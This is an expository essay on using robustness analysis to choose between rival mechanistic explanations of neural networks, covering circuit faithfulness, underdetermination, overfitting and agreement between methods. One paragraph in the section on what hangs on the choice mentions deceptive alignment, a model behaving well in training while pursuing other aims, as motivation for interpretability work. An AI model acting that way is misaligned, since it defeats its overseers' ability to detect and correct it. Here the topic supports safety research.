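# Robustness analysis as a way to choose between mechanistic explanations that all fit the evidence

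## The choice to be made and the terms it needs

Robustness analysis, an idea from the philosophy of science, means checking whether a result still holds when the method, setting or assumptions change. Researchers who study artificial neural networks often have to choose between several explanations of how a network produces some behaviour, all of which pass the same tests. Under robustness analysis, the rule is to prefer the explanation that many independent methods support, even if a rival fits the data better.

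In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two sets of internal connections that could each explain how GPT-2, a small language model, performs the same simple task. One set has 1,158 connections and the other has 1,289, but they share only 96, about 4 per cent of the combined total. With everything outside either set switched off, the model still gets every test sentence right. Removing either set and keeping the rest of the network lowers accuracy to about 46 per cent, no better than choosing between two names at random. Each set therefore looks both sufficient and necessary for the task.

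To get this result, Chen and colleagues had to make their search penalise any connection that an earlier diagram had already used. The pair of diagrams therefore shows that such rivals exist, but it is weak evidence about how often two analysts would arrive at them without such a penalty. Someone who has both diagrams still can't use the score to choose between them, because both have the top score.

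### Mechanistic explanations and circuits

A mechanistic explanation explains a behaviour in terms of a system's parts, what they do and how they are organised. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, take this idea from the life sciences and argue that researchers should study a trained network much as biologists study an organism. Programmers choose a network's architecture, but training sets its millions of internal numbers, and nobody designs the resulting organisation.

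The main example is the image classifier InceptionV1, in which researchers traced how the network detects curves. Early filters respond to edges at particular angles, later units combine these into lines and rough curves, and units after that combine those into clean curves. The mechanism involves more than 50,000 parameters, yet a few English sentences can describe it. Behavioural testing alone would have produced a list of which pictures trigger which responses.

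*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that the obvious units of a network, such as single neurons, often don't correspond to any one function. So an analyst has to decide what to count as a part before explaining anything, and two analysts can decide differently.

The most common form of mechanistic explanation for language models is the circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections said to produce a given behaviour. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). The heads move information from one word's position to another's, and the MLP transforms the information at each position. Every component adds its output to a running total that all later components take as input, so almost any component can influence any later one. The network has 32,491 of these connections if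 the three kinds of input to a head are counted separately, and a circuit keeps only a few of them.

### The task that most of the experiments use

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced indirect object identification, the task on which Chen and colleagues found their pair. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A three-step recipe solves the task: find all the names, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

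*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) explains that the task suits this kind of work because the right answer is a single token, which makes scoring easy, and because researchers can vary the names, places and sentence patterns in a controlled way. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 generated sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* puts the model's accuracy nearer 80 per cent, presumably because that study required more than ranking the right name above the one wrong name.

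Wang and colleagues' circuit consists of 26 attention heads, and its main groups match the recipe. Some heads detect that a name has occurred before. Others use that signal to turn later heads' attention away from the repeated name. The last group, the name mover heads, copies the remaining name to the output. When the team switched off all the name movers at once, performance dropped by only 5 per cent, because other heads that normally do little of this work compensated.

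### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

To test a circuit, an analyst has to run it without the rest of the network. The analyst can't just delete the other components, because later components take their outputs as input. Those outputs have to be replaced with other values, and the choice of values can change the test's result considerably.

Ablation means switching off an internal activation (the number or list of numbers that a component outputs). The crudest version sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value of what they receive, and zero may be far from that average. They instead set the activation to its average over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These sentences keep the grammar and still contain names,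 but no name repeats, so they lack the information needed for the task.

Patching replaces the activation with one from another input. An analyst might run the model on the Mary sentence, insert one head's output from the Gary sentence, and check whether the model still favours "Mary". Analysts use both techniques for two purposes. They intervene on one part at a time to find the components that matter, and then ablate everything outside the proposed circuit to see whether the circuit can perform the task alone.

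Fit is how closely an explanation reproduces the observed data or behaviour, and for circuits researchers usually call it faithfulness. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the formula that goes with the naming task. The model assigns each possible next word a raw score, called a logit. Subtract the wrong name's logit from the right name's, and call the result $d_{\text{model}}$ for the full model and $d_{\text{circuit}}$ for the model with everything outside the circuit ablated. Then

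$$\text{faithfulness} = 100 \times \frac{d_{\text{circuit}}}{d_{\text{model}}}$$

This is the percentage of the full model's preference for the right name that the circuit keeps. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the full model preferred the right name by 3.56 on average and the circuit by about 3.10, which gives 87 per cent. The MLPs were left running throughout, so they contributed to the circuit's result along with the heads.

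Miller and colleagues found that scores like that are highly sensitive to the choices made in ablation, and that no two of the seven earlier studies they compared used the same combination of choices. Wang and colleagues found a different problem. A simplified version of their circuit, without the backup heads and some heads that push against the right answer, came within 0.1 of the full model's preference, while the fuller circuit missed by 0.46. Choosing on fit alone would therefore favor the circuit that leaves out known parts of the mechanism.

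They also tested what they call completeness by knocking out the same components in the circuit and in the full model and checking whether the two still behaved alike. The simplified circuit did visibly worse than the fuller one under random knockouts. But when the team searched for the most damaging knockouts, the fuller circuit did badly too, with gaps of up to 3.09 between it and the full model.

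Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's own. The percentage above measures behavioural faithfulness, but people want explanatory faithfulness from a mechanistic explanation.

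### Underdetermination and overfitting

Underdetermination occurs when the available evidence does not single out one of several incompatible explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with a shopping bill. Someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They could not have bought six oranges, but they could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples.

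Counting the fruit would settle the matter. Philosophers call this kind of underdetermination transient, because more evidence removes it. Permanent underdetermination remains even with all possible evidence. The worrying case for someone choosing between circuits is an intermediate one, in which the tie remains after using all the evidence that a given standard admits. For example, if the standard admits only the total on the bill, checking the total again can't show how many oranges there were.

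Both cases arise with networks. Two circuits might perform equally well on ordinary test sentences but differently on sentences in which both names occur twice. The analyst then needs to test more sentences. Wang and colleagues describe a toy model in which two identical, separate circuits run side by side, and either one suffices for the right answer. An analyst who finds only one of them has a circuit that is perfectly faithful on every possible sentence. More sentences won't help here, but a different kind of test will, such as knocking out the circuit already found and seeing that the model still answers correctly.

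Researchers disagree about whether a network has a single best explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network contains one ideal explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can approach more or less closely. Chen and colleagues conclude that no single circuit should be called *the* mechanism for a task, and offer a mathematical argument that rival circuits arise naturally in large models. If they are right, there may be no single circuit for different methods to converge on, though agreement between methods could still identify something that the rivals share.

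A failed test can also leave open whether the hypothesis is wrong. The encyclopedia traces this point to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued that scientists always test a hypothesis together with background assumptions. When a circuit scores badly, the circuit may be wrong, or the value that the analyst substituted for the ablated activations may have disrupted the rest of the network.

Overfitting is a separate problem. It means gaining fit by treating noise or accidents of the sample as part of the mechanism. Say the true relation between two quantities is $y = 2x$, and an instrument with an error of half a unit gives these readings:

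| $x$ | true $y$ | reading | straight line | cubic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 10 | none taken | 9.5 | 2.5 |

The best straight line, $y = 0.5 + 1.8x$, misses every reading by 0.2 or 0.6. A cubic curve is flexible enough to pass through all four readings exactly, but in doing so it fits the instrument's errors. At $x = 5$, where nobody took a reading, the line is off by 0.5 and the cubic by 7.5.

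An analyst who picks from 32,491 connections to match a model's output on a finite batch of sentences has far more freedom than someone fitting a cubic. Fit can therefore fail as a guide, either because several explanations fit equally well (underdetermination) or because the best-fitting one is wrong (overfitting).

### Two meanings of robustness

In machine learning, "robust" usually describes a network that still performs well when someone alters its inputs. Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. CLIP classifies an apple as a phone if the apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it. GPT-2 small has a similar weakness. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentions Mary a second time, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time, up from under 1 per cent.

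Robustness analysis tests whether different methods lead to the same explanation. In the work on curve detectors, for example, researchers first generated artificial images that excite the relevant units as strongly as possible. They then checked the units' responses to natural photographs, and used synthetic shapes to rule out the possibility that the units recognise particular curved objects. Finally, they built a curve detector by setting the weights by hand, and found that it responded much as the original did. Each method could have gone wrong, but it's harder to see how all of them would go wrong in the same direction.

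An explanation of a network can be robust even when the network is fragile. For example, researchers found units in CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its written name, which explains why the model can misidentify an object labelled with the wrong name.

### What hangs on the choice

The choice between two good circuits matters when someone uses the explanation to go beyond the tests. If the only aim is to predict the model's output on sentences like those already tested, either circuit will do.

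Safety work does this routinely. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under training while pursuing other aims. Many researchers hope that looking inside models will help. But if the naming task were a dangerous behaviour, and engineers tried to remove it by disabling the name mover heads, they would be acting on a well-supported explanation and the behaviour would continue almost unchanged.

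Legal filings raise the same issue. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation that covers "the general logic of the AI system", and gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to an explanation. These passages don't mention circuits, but a provider could well offer a circuit as the technical content. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, argues that such a filing is worth something only if a second competent analyst, with the same system and the same tool, would file something compatible. His preprint covers only one model, GPT-2 small, and one task. In that experiment, switching between two defensible settings changed the filed statement in 73.2 per cent of pairs.

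Anyone choosing between explanations, or judging someone else's choice, should first check whether the explanations conflict. Two circuits that look different may implement the same computation, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues happens in some cases. If the explanations do conflict, the analyst must decide whether to prefer the one that different methods agree on or the one that fits best. Social scientists and philosophers who build causal models from noisy case data have studied this question the most, and they have turned agreement into a score that a computer can calculate. The analyst then needs a comparable measure for circuits, and a check that the methods are independent, since five methods with a common source of error can all give the same wrong result. Finally, the analyst should test the measure on networks whose mechanism is already known, and on random networks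 where there is nothing to find, to see whether the methods tend to agree on correct explanations.

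## Finding out whether rival explanations exist and really conflict

Two explanations can predict the right output for every possible input and still describe different computations. For example, the exclusive-or function (XOR) takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. One way to compute it is "a or b, but not both", and another is "a without b, or b without a".

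| a | b | a or b | both | a or b, but not both | a without b | b without a | a without b, or b without a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two output columns are identical, and the four rows cover every possible input, so further behavioural testing cannot distinguish the formulas. But their intermediate steps differ. When both inputs are 1, "a or b, but not both" has two intermediate values of 1, while "a without b, or b without a" has two intermediate values of 0. To find out which formula a network uses, an analyst has to inspect or change its intermediate values.

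### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example, which computes XOR perfectly, has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They define an explanation as an algorithm built from logic gates (simple operations such as "and", "or" and "not") together with a mapping from the algorithm's variables to neurons.

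Researchers usually look for such explanations in one of two ways, and many do it by locating a circuit and then interpreting it. To test this strategy, the team ran every possible sub-network with the rest of the network removed and kept the ones that made no errors. They then went through each surviving circuit layer by layer and listed every logic gate consistent with each neuron's activations. For instance, a neuron could count as an "and" gate if some threshold separated its activation on the input (1, 1) from its activations on the other three inputs.

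Other researchers state an algorithm and then try to locate it in the network. Here the team ran the network on one input (the base) and patched the chosen neurons from another (the source). They did the same to the matching variable in the algorithm and compared the outputs, a procedure called an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs on which the outputs match:

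$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,\,s}\mathbf{1}\big[N_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b) = A_{v\leftarrow v(s)}(b)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of possible inputs, $b$ is the base and $s$ is the source. $N$ is the network, with the neurons $V$ set to their activations on $s$. $A$ is the algorithm, with the variable $v$ set to its value on $s$. The bracket equals 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the variable is "both", the base is (1, 1) and the source is (1, 0). In the algorithm, "both" drops from 1 to 0 and the output changes from 0 to 1. If the mapping is right, patching the neurons will change the network's output in the same way.

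The search found 85 circuits that made no errors. They had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit. When the team started from algorithms instead, it tried only two candidates and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each.

When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit counts are underestimates because the team left out the densest circuits to keep the search manageable.

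Changes in training did not reliably reduce the number of explanations. Networks trained to compute more functions at once had fewer explanations each, up to about four functions, presumably because they had less spare capacity. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but not the number of places in the network where each could be located. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but each circuit had so many more interpretations that the total number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Unbalanced training data increased the number of circuits.

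Exhaustive search isn't possible in a large network, but the team could still look for counterexamples. They trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Any working circuit through the earlier layers can continue into any of these.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, varied the design and training of similar networks to find out when rivals appear. Wider hidden layers again produced significantly more equivalent circuits. Methods that push a network to use fewer connections correlated only weakly with uniqueness, but task complexity was a strong predictor. On simpler tasks, networks collapsed to one causal pathway but had increasingly redundant circuits. An analyst should therefore expect the most rivals when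 a large network does an easy task, as GPT-2 arguably does in the naming task. Still, both studies used tiny networks and logical functions, so they can't show how many rivals a language model has.

### What counts as incompatible

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same explanatory goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different computational abstractions. The explanations can describe different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

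By this definition, some pairs count as incompatible even though nobody would have to choose between them. The team tried 56 formulas on another XOR network, and four had perfect mappings. One amounts to "a or b, and not both", and another to "not (both or neither)". These are logically equivalent, and they map onto the same neurons, with a 1 in one formula wherever the other has a 0. They differ only in labelling, so no experiment could tell them apart.

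Explanations can also differ about location without conflicting. In the same network, the value "a or b" could be matched to either of two neurons. The network may compute the value twice, in which case an analyst who names one neuron and an analyst who names the other are both right, provided that neither claims to have found the only one.

So the raw counts overstate how many real choices there are. But labelling and duplication don't account for all the explanations counted, as a pair of interpretations at the end of this section shows.

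### Mappings flexible enough to fit almost anything

Some apparent rivals result from the search method. Méloux and colleagues assigned variables to whole neurons, but large networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Researchers therefore use a reversible function, called an alignment map, to convert a layer's activations into an equal number of new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates between inputs, then convert everything back. Most studies allow only linear maps, which rotate or reflect the axes.

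Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that, under certain assumptions, some alignment map will perfectly fit any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The assumptions are:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- the network solves the task;
- at every layer, different inputs produce different activations;
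- at every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output;
- the order of the algorithm's steps can match the order of the network's layers.

Roughly, if a layer still distinguishes every input, a flexible enough map can read any variable from it, including variables the network never uses. And if every output can be produced by some activation of the layer, the map can insert one that produces the output the algorithm requires.

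The team then tried this on the naming task, using the Pythia family of language models. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet with a small reversible neural network as the alignment map, the algorithm fitted models of every size, and it perfectly fitted untrained models with random weights. A random model has no mechanism for finding the right name, so the fit must have come from the map.

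There are some ways to limit the damage. For the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also learn part of the task. The flexible maps failed on test sentences with names that weren't in the training sentences, which suggests that they had memorised particular names. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. Not every algorithm fits in practice, either. In a different task, one candidate stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map they tried, although they think a more powerful map would have succeeded.

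When a second algorithm fits, the analyst should therefore check how flexible the mapping between it and the network was. If the same kind of mapping also fits the algorithm to a random network, the algorithm isn't yet a rival explanation.

### Different circuits with the same mechanism

Circuits can also look like rivals because the search for them is unstable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Alireza Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on a copying task. The model is given a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", and should continue with "D". The team built sequences from five sets of words: four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and a control mixture. They searched for circuits three times per word set in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

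The circuits differed a lot. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 36.6 per cent of their combined connections, but two from the same band shared only 38.5 per cent, so most of the variation came from repeating the search. Circuits for rarer words were larger in four of the five models. Without the same-band comparison, someone looking at the diagrams might conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

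The team then tested whether the differences had any effect by adding the connections that appeared for only one band to the core that all the circuits shared. These connections improved accuracy on the other bands by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own. In every model but the smallest, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the gap between that core and the full circuits. Interchange interventions were also as accurate between bands as within a band, to within 0.004.

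The transfer results alone wouldn't be enough to show a single mechanism. The two XOR formulas at the start of this section also work on each other's inputs, even though they are different algorithms. The shared connections and the interchange interventions are better evidence because they concern what happens inside the model.

The team also checked whether the test could detect two mechanisms when there really were two. They trained small models on a task in which one cue means "copy from the prompt" and another means "ignore the prompt and use a memorised table". In six of these models, they confirmed by ablation that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLPs. The same search then found circuits that shared 79 per cent of their connections when they came from the same rule, but only 21 per cent when they came from different rules. Connections specific to one rule did not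 help with the other.

In the largest model, circuits for common words reached only 71.7 per cent accuracy on rare words, against 92.1 per cent for rare-word circuits on common words. The team attributes the gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. That seems plausible, since neither the size difference nor the asymmetry appeared in a second task, matching verbs to their subjects. The analysis treated each connection as a unit across all word positions, so it could have missed finer specialisation.

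Scoring can also hide differences between circuits. Many studies score a circuit with every outgoing connection of its components, including connections that the search rejected. When the team scored the shared core this way, its accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. These extra connections can therefore make an incomplete circuit look as good as a complete one.

The number of circuits is a poor guide to the number of mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concerns several circuits for one mechanism, whereas *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that different examples of one task can rely on different mechanisms, which standard methods merge into a single circuit. It proposes grouping the examples by mechanism first and then looking for a circuit for each group. The quality of the grouping depends on how well the method estimates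 which connections matter for each example.

### When several explanations can be acceptable together

Explanatory pluralism is the view that science often needs several explanations of one thing, each suited to a different purpose. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* applies this view to neural networks and rejects the idea that a network has one true decomposition into parts. In neuroscience, for example, one explanation can treat a neuron's firing as a basic step while another explains the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is more real than the other. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, and the best one for controlling a model's outputs may not be the best one for detecting deception.

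Many explanations that seem to conflict are compatible because one adds detail to the other. For example, one explanation of the naming task gives a three-step procedure, and another lists the 26 attention heads that carry it out.

Pluralism helps less when two accounts address the same question at the same level of detail. Méloux and colleagues deliberately fixed both, so their rival explanations can't all be answers to different questions. They consider the pragmatic reply that any explanation will do if it lets people predict and control the network. That is reasonable if the explanations lead to the same actions. But if one account implies that disabling a component will stop a behaviour and another implies that it won't, an engineer who plans to disable it can't accept both.

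### A test for a real conflict

Two accounts conflict if they predict different results for at least one intervention. An analyst can often work this out on paper before experimenting on the network.

For example, Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit in the second XOR network. Two of these differ only about the output neuron. In both, a neuron called "equal" is on when inputs a and b are equal, and a neuron called "not both" is on unless both inputs are 1. In one interpretation, the output is 1 whenever "equal" is off, but in the other, "not both" must also be on.

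| Run | "equal" | "not both" | Output if only "equal" matters | Output if both neurons matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1), with "equal" patched from (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The interpretations predict the same output on every ordinary input but different outputs on the patched run, so at least one of them is wrong. The two formulas that differ only in labelling predict the same output under every possible patch, so they don't conflict.

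One objection is that the network never reaches the patched state by itself, so the intervention may activate a normally dormant pathway and reveal little about how the network usually works. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute of this kind, in which defenders of one method replied that its explanations were still useful for prediction and control. How much the objection matters depends on what the explanation is for. It matters less to someone who intends to edit the network, because they will put it into unusual states and need to know what it does there.

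The same reasoning applies to the two sets of connections that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2. Two analysts can both be right that their own set is enough for the task, but they conflict if each claims to have found the whole mechanism. Removing either set makes the model fail, but it also removes the 96 connections that the sets share, and losing those might be what causes the failure. A sharper test would remove only the 1,062 connections that belong to the smaller set alone. If the larger set is the whole mechanism, the model should still choose the right name, and if the smaller set is, accuracy should collapse. The analyst could then repeat the test with the 1,193 connections that belong only to the larger set. If the model still chose the right name in both tests, neither set would be the whole mechanism, and the two sets would be different routes by which the model reaches the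 same answer.

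## Choosing the criterion: agreement between methods or best fit

If an analyst can run an experiment for which two explanations predict different results, they should use it to choose between them. But this isn't always possible. The XOR network in the last section had far too many interpretations to compare pair by pair, and someone judging a published circuit may not have access to the model. In these cases, analysts need a rule for which explanation to believe in the meantime. The usual rule is to pick the explanation that fits best, and the alternative is to pick the one that independent methods agree on.

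### The case for best fit

The argument for fit goes like this:

1. If an explanation is right, the network will behave as the explanation predicts.
2. So if the network behaves differently, the explanation is wrong about something.
3. The best-fitting explanation has the smallest misses.
4. So analysts should prefer the best-fitting explanation.

The first two steps are hard to deny, and they hold better for networks than for most things scientists study. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can observe a network exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly. Researchers therefore can't blame a failed prediction on a faulty instrument, though they can still blame the ablation.

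Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. A miss is a sign of error, but an explanation with no misses can still be wrong, as the two XOR formulas showed. A smaller miss also doesn't always mean that an explanation is closer to the truth. In the first section's example, the true relation was $y = 2x$, and that line misses each of the four instrument readings by 0.5, so its squared misses add up to 1.0. The squared misses of the best-fitting straight line add up to 0.8, and those of the cubic curve to 0. Ranking by fit therefore puts the true line last. Different readings wouldn't have helped much, because the best-fitting straight line, by definition, fits at least as well as the true one.

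### What held-out data can catch

Defenders of fit can reasonably reply that explanations should be scored on data not used to build them. One more reading, at $x = 5$, would have revealed the cubic curve's error.

The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober explain why this works in *Prediction versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004). They compare two scientists whose theories fit the same data. One saw all the data before choosing a theory, and the other saw only part of it and correctly predicted the rest. They argue that the second theory usually deserves more trust, because the first scientist could have fitted the theory to noise. If the second scientist had done that, the predictions would probably have failed.

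The second scientist loses this advantage if the first one guarded against overfitting in some other way. One such guard is the Akaike information criterion, which subtracts a penalty for every adjustable number in a theory:

$$\text{score} = \log L - k$$

Here $L$ is the probability of the data according to the fitted theory, and $k$ is the number of adjustable numbers. Suppose the instrument's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then, leaving out a constant that is the same for every curve, $\log L$ is $-2$ times the sum of the squared misses. The straight line has two adjustable numbers and scores $-1.6 - 2 = -3.6$. The cubic has four and scores $0 - 4 = -4$. The line scores higher, but four readings are too few to trust the result much.

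An automated search that picks connections to match a model's output on a batch of sentences is in the position of the scientist who saw everything. Its score on those sentences is weak evidence, and a score on sentences with new names and patterns is much better evidence.

But held-out data help only against overfitting. They don't help when rival explanations make the same predictions for every input, as the two XOR formulas do. They can also fail when the rivals make different predictions, if the fitting method is flexible enough.

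### An experiment on best fit

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether the best-fitting model is the right one in a setting where they knew which model was right. They studied human judgement rather than circuits. Psychologists often use image-recognition networks as models of how people see, and prefer the network that best predicts people's responses.

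The data came from a task in which people look at three photographs and pick the odd one out. A network represents each photograph as a list of numbers, from which researchers can calculate how similar any two photographs are. The network's prediction is that people will choose the photograph outside the most similar pair. For photographs $a$, $b$ and $c$, the probability of choosing $a$ is

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T} + e^{S_{ac}/T} + e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

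where $S_{bc}$ is the similarity of $b$ and $c$, and $T$ controls how random the choices are. If a dog and a wolf have a similarity of 2, each has a similarity of 0 to a car, and $T$ is 1, the predicted chance of choosing the car is 79 per cent.

Researchers usually let each network adjust before they compare it with people. They fit a table of weights that stretches and mixes the network's numbers so as to match human choices as closely as possible. Avitan and Golan did this for 20 networks, using about 4.5 million human judgements. They also set $T$ for each network so that its simulated choices varied as much as real people's. (A person's answer matches the majority of other people's only 67.8 per cent of the time.)

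Avitan and Golan then replaced the people with one of the networks. They used it to generate artificial answers, refitted all 20 networks to those answers from scratch, and tested how well each predicted further answers about photographs not used in the fitting. If best fit is a good criterion, the network that produced the answers should predict best. They ran this test 600 times for each of 18 amounts of data.

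With a few thousand judgements, the right network won less than 20 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance. With 100,000, which they describe as typical of small-scale experiments, it won less than half the time, and with 4.2 million, less than 80 per cent. When they added ten more networks, the figure levelled off near 70 per cent.

Two details make this worse for the criterion: every score came from held-out data, so ordinary overfitting can't be the whole explanation, and the errors were systematic. One network, a version of CLIP, repeatedly scored highest when another network had produced the answers. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights didn't help. Networks were harder to identify if the fitting had changed their similarities a lot, presumably because it had removed much of what made them distinctive.

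Less flexible fitting made the right network easier to identify, but it also made all the networks worse at predicting human responses. With the most flexible fitting, several networks predicted the real human data almost as well as human inconsistency allows, and none was significantly better than all the others. An analyst who cared only about fit would therefore choose the most flexible method, which is the worst for telling the networks apart.

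The exact percentages depend on the 20 networks and the task, so they don't carry over to circuits. But the study's design favored best fit in one way, because the right answer was always among the candidates, which isn't guaranteed when comparing circuits.

### The case for agreement

The argument for agreement needs different premises:

1. Several methods, each of which could be wrong, give the same result.
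2. The methods' errors have no common source.
3. So if the result were false, their agreement would be an unlikely coincidence.
4. If the result is true, their agreement is what one would expect.
5. So the agreement is evidence that the result is true.

The strength of agreement as evidence depends almost entirely on whether the methods' errors are independent. Suppose three methods each test whether an attention head belongs to a circuit, each is right 80 per cent of the time, and the two answers were equally likely beforehand. If the errors are independent, all three will be right 51.2 per cent of the time and all three wrong 0.8 per cent of the time. So when they agree, the chance that they are right is 51.2 out of 52, or 98.5 per cent. If they share one flaw and always err together, that chance is only 80 per cent, the same as for a single method.

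The idea goes back to population biology. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, observed that a faithful model of a real population might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, and that nobody could solve it or understand the answer. Every usable model therefore contains false simplifications, and it can be hard to tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins's solution, which he summarized as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", was to treat the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models lead to similar results, the shared result depends relatively little on the details of any one model.

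His main example is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. He derived this from two models with different assumptions about the environment, but in both he assumed that evolution moves towards the best possible population and left out genetics. So he added a third model with an explicit genetic mechanism and got a similar result. He had identified what the first two models had in common and varied it, which is more useful than adding another model of the same kind.

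Levins also gave an example that fails. In a standard equation for population growth, a high growth rate $r$ leads to a smaller average population, because a fast-growing population also crashes faster when it exceeds what its environment can support. But add a constant rate of loss $p$ to outside predators, and the population settles at

$$x = K\left(1 - \frac{p}{r}\right)$$

where $K$ is the number that the environment can support. With $K = 1000$ and $p = 0.1$, raising $r$ from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the population from 500 to 800. One small realistic change reverses the result, so Levins called it fragile and said that nobody should assert it as a biological fact.

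### From a shared result to a shared cause

*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg 2006) divides the method into stages. The modeller first looks for a result that a varied group of models share, and then for a shared structure that produces it. Next, the modeller states the link as a conditional, "other things being equal, if this structure is present, this result will follow", and interprets it as a claim about the world. Finally, the modeller checks how far the models can change before the structure stops producing the result.

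Philosophers usually illustrate this with predators and their prey. If $x$ is the number of prey and $y$ the number of predators, the simplest model is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha x - \beta x y \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -\gamma y + \delta x y$$

Prey multiply at rate $\alpha$ and predators die at rate $\gamma$. The terms with $xy$ represent predators eating prey, which reduces the prey population $x$ and increases the predator population $y$. Both populations stay constant when $x = \gamma/\delta$ and $y = \alpha/\beta$. If a poison kills both species at an extra rate $\varepsilon$, these constant levels become $x = (\gamma + \varepsilon)/\delta$ and $y = (\alpha - \varepsilon)/\beta$. There are then more prey and fewer predators than before, even though the poison kills both.

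That might be an accident of a very simple model. The table shows what happens in two other versions, one in which 20 prey can always hide and another in which there is only enough food for 400 prey. The numbers are invented ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.02$, $\gamma = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.005$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$).

| Version of the model | Prey before | Prey after | Predators before | Predators after |
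|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest version | 100 | 120 | 50 | 45 |
| 20 prey can hide | 120 | 140 | 60 | 52.5 |
| Limited food for prey | 100 | 120 | 37.5 | 30 |

The populations differ between versions, but prey always rise and predators always fall. In every version, more predators mean slower growth for prey, and more prey mean faster growth for predators. The agreement supports a link between this shared structure and the direction of the change, but not any particular number in the table.

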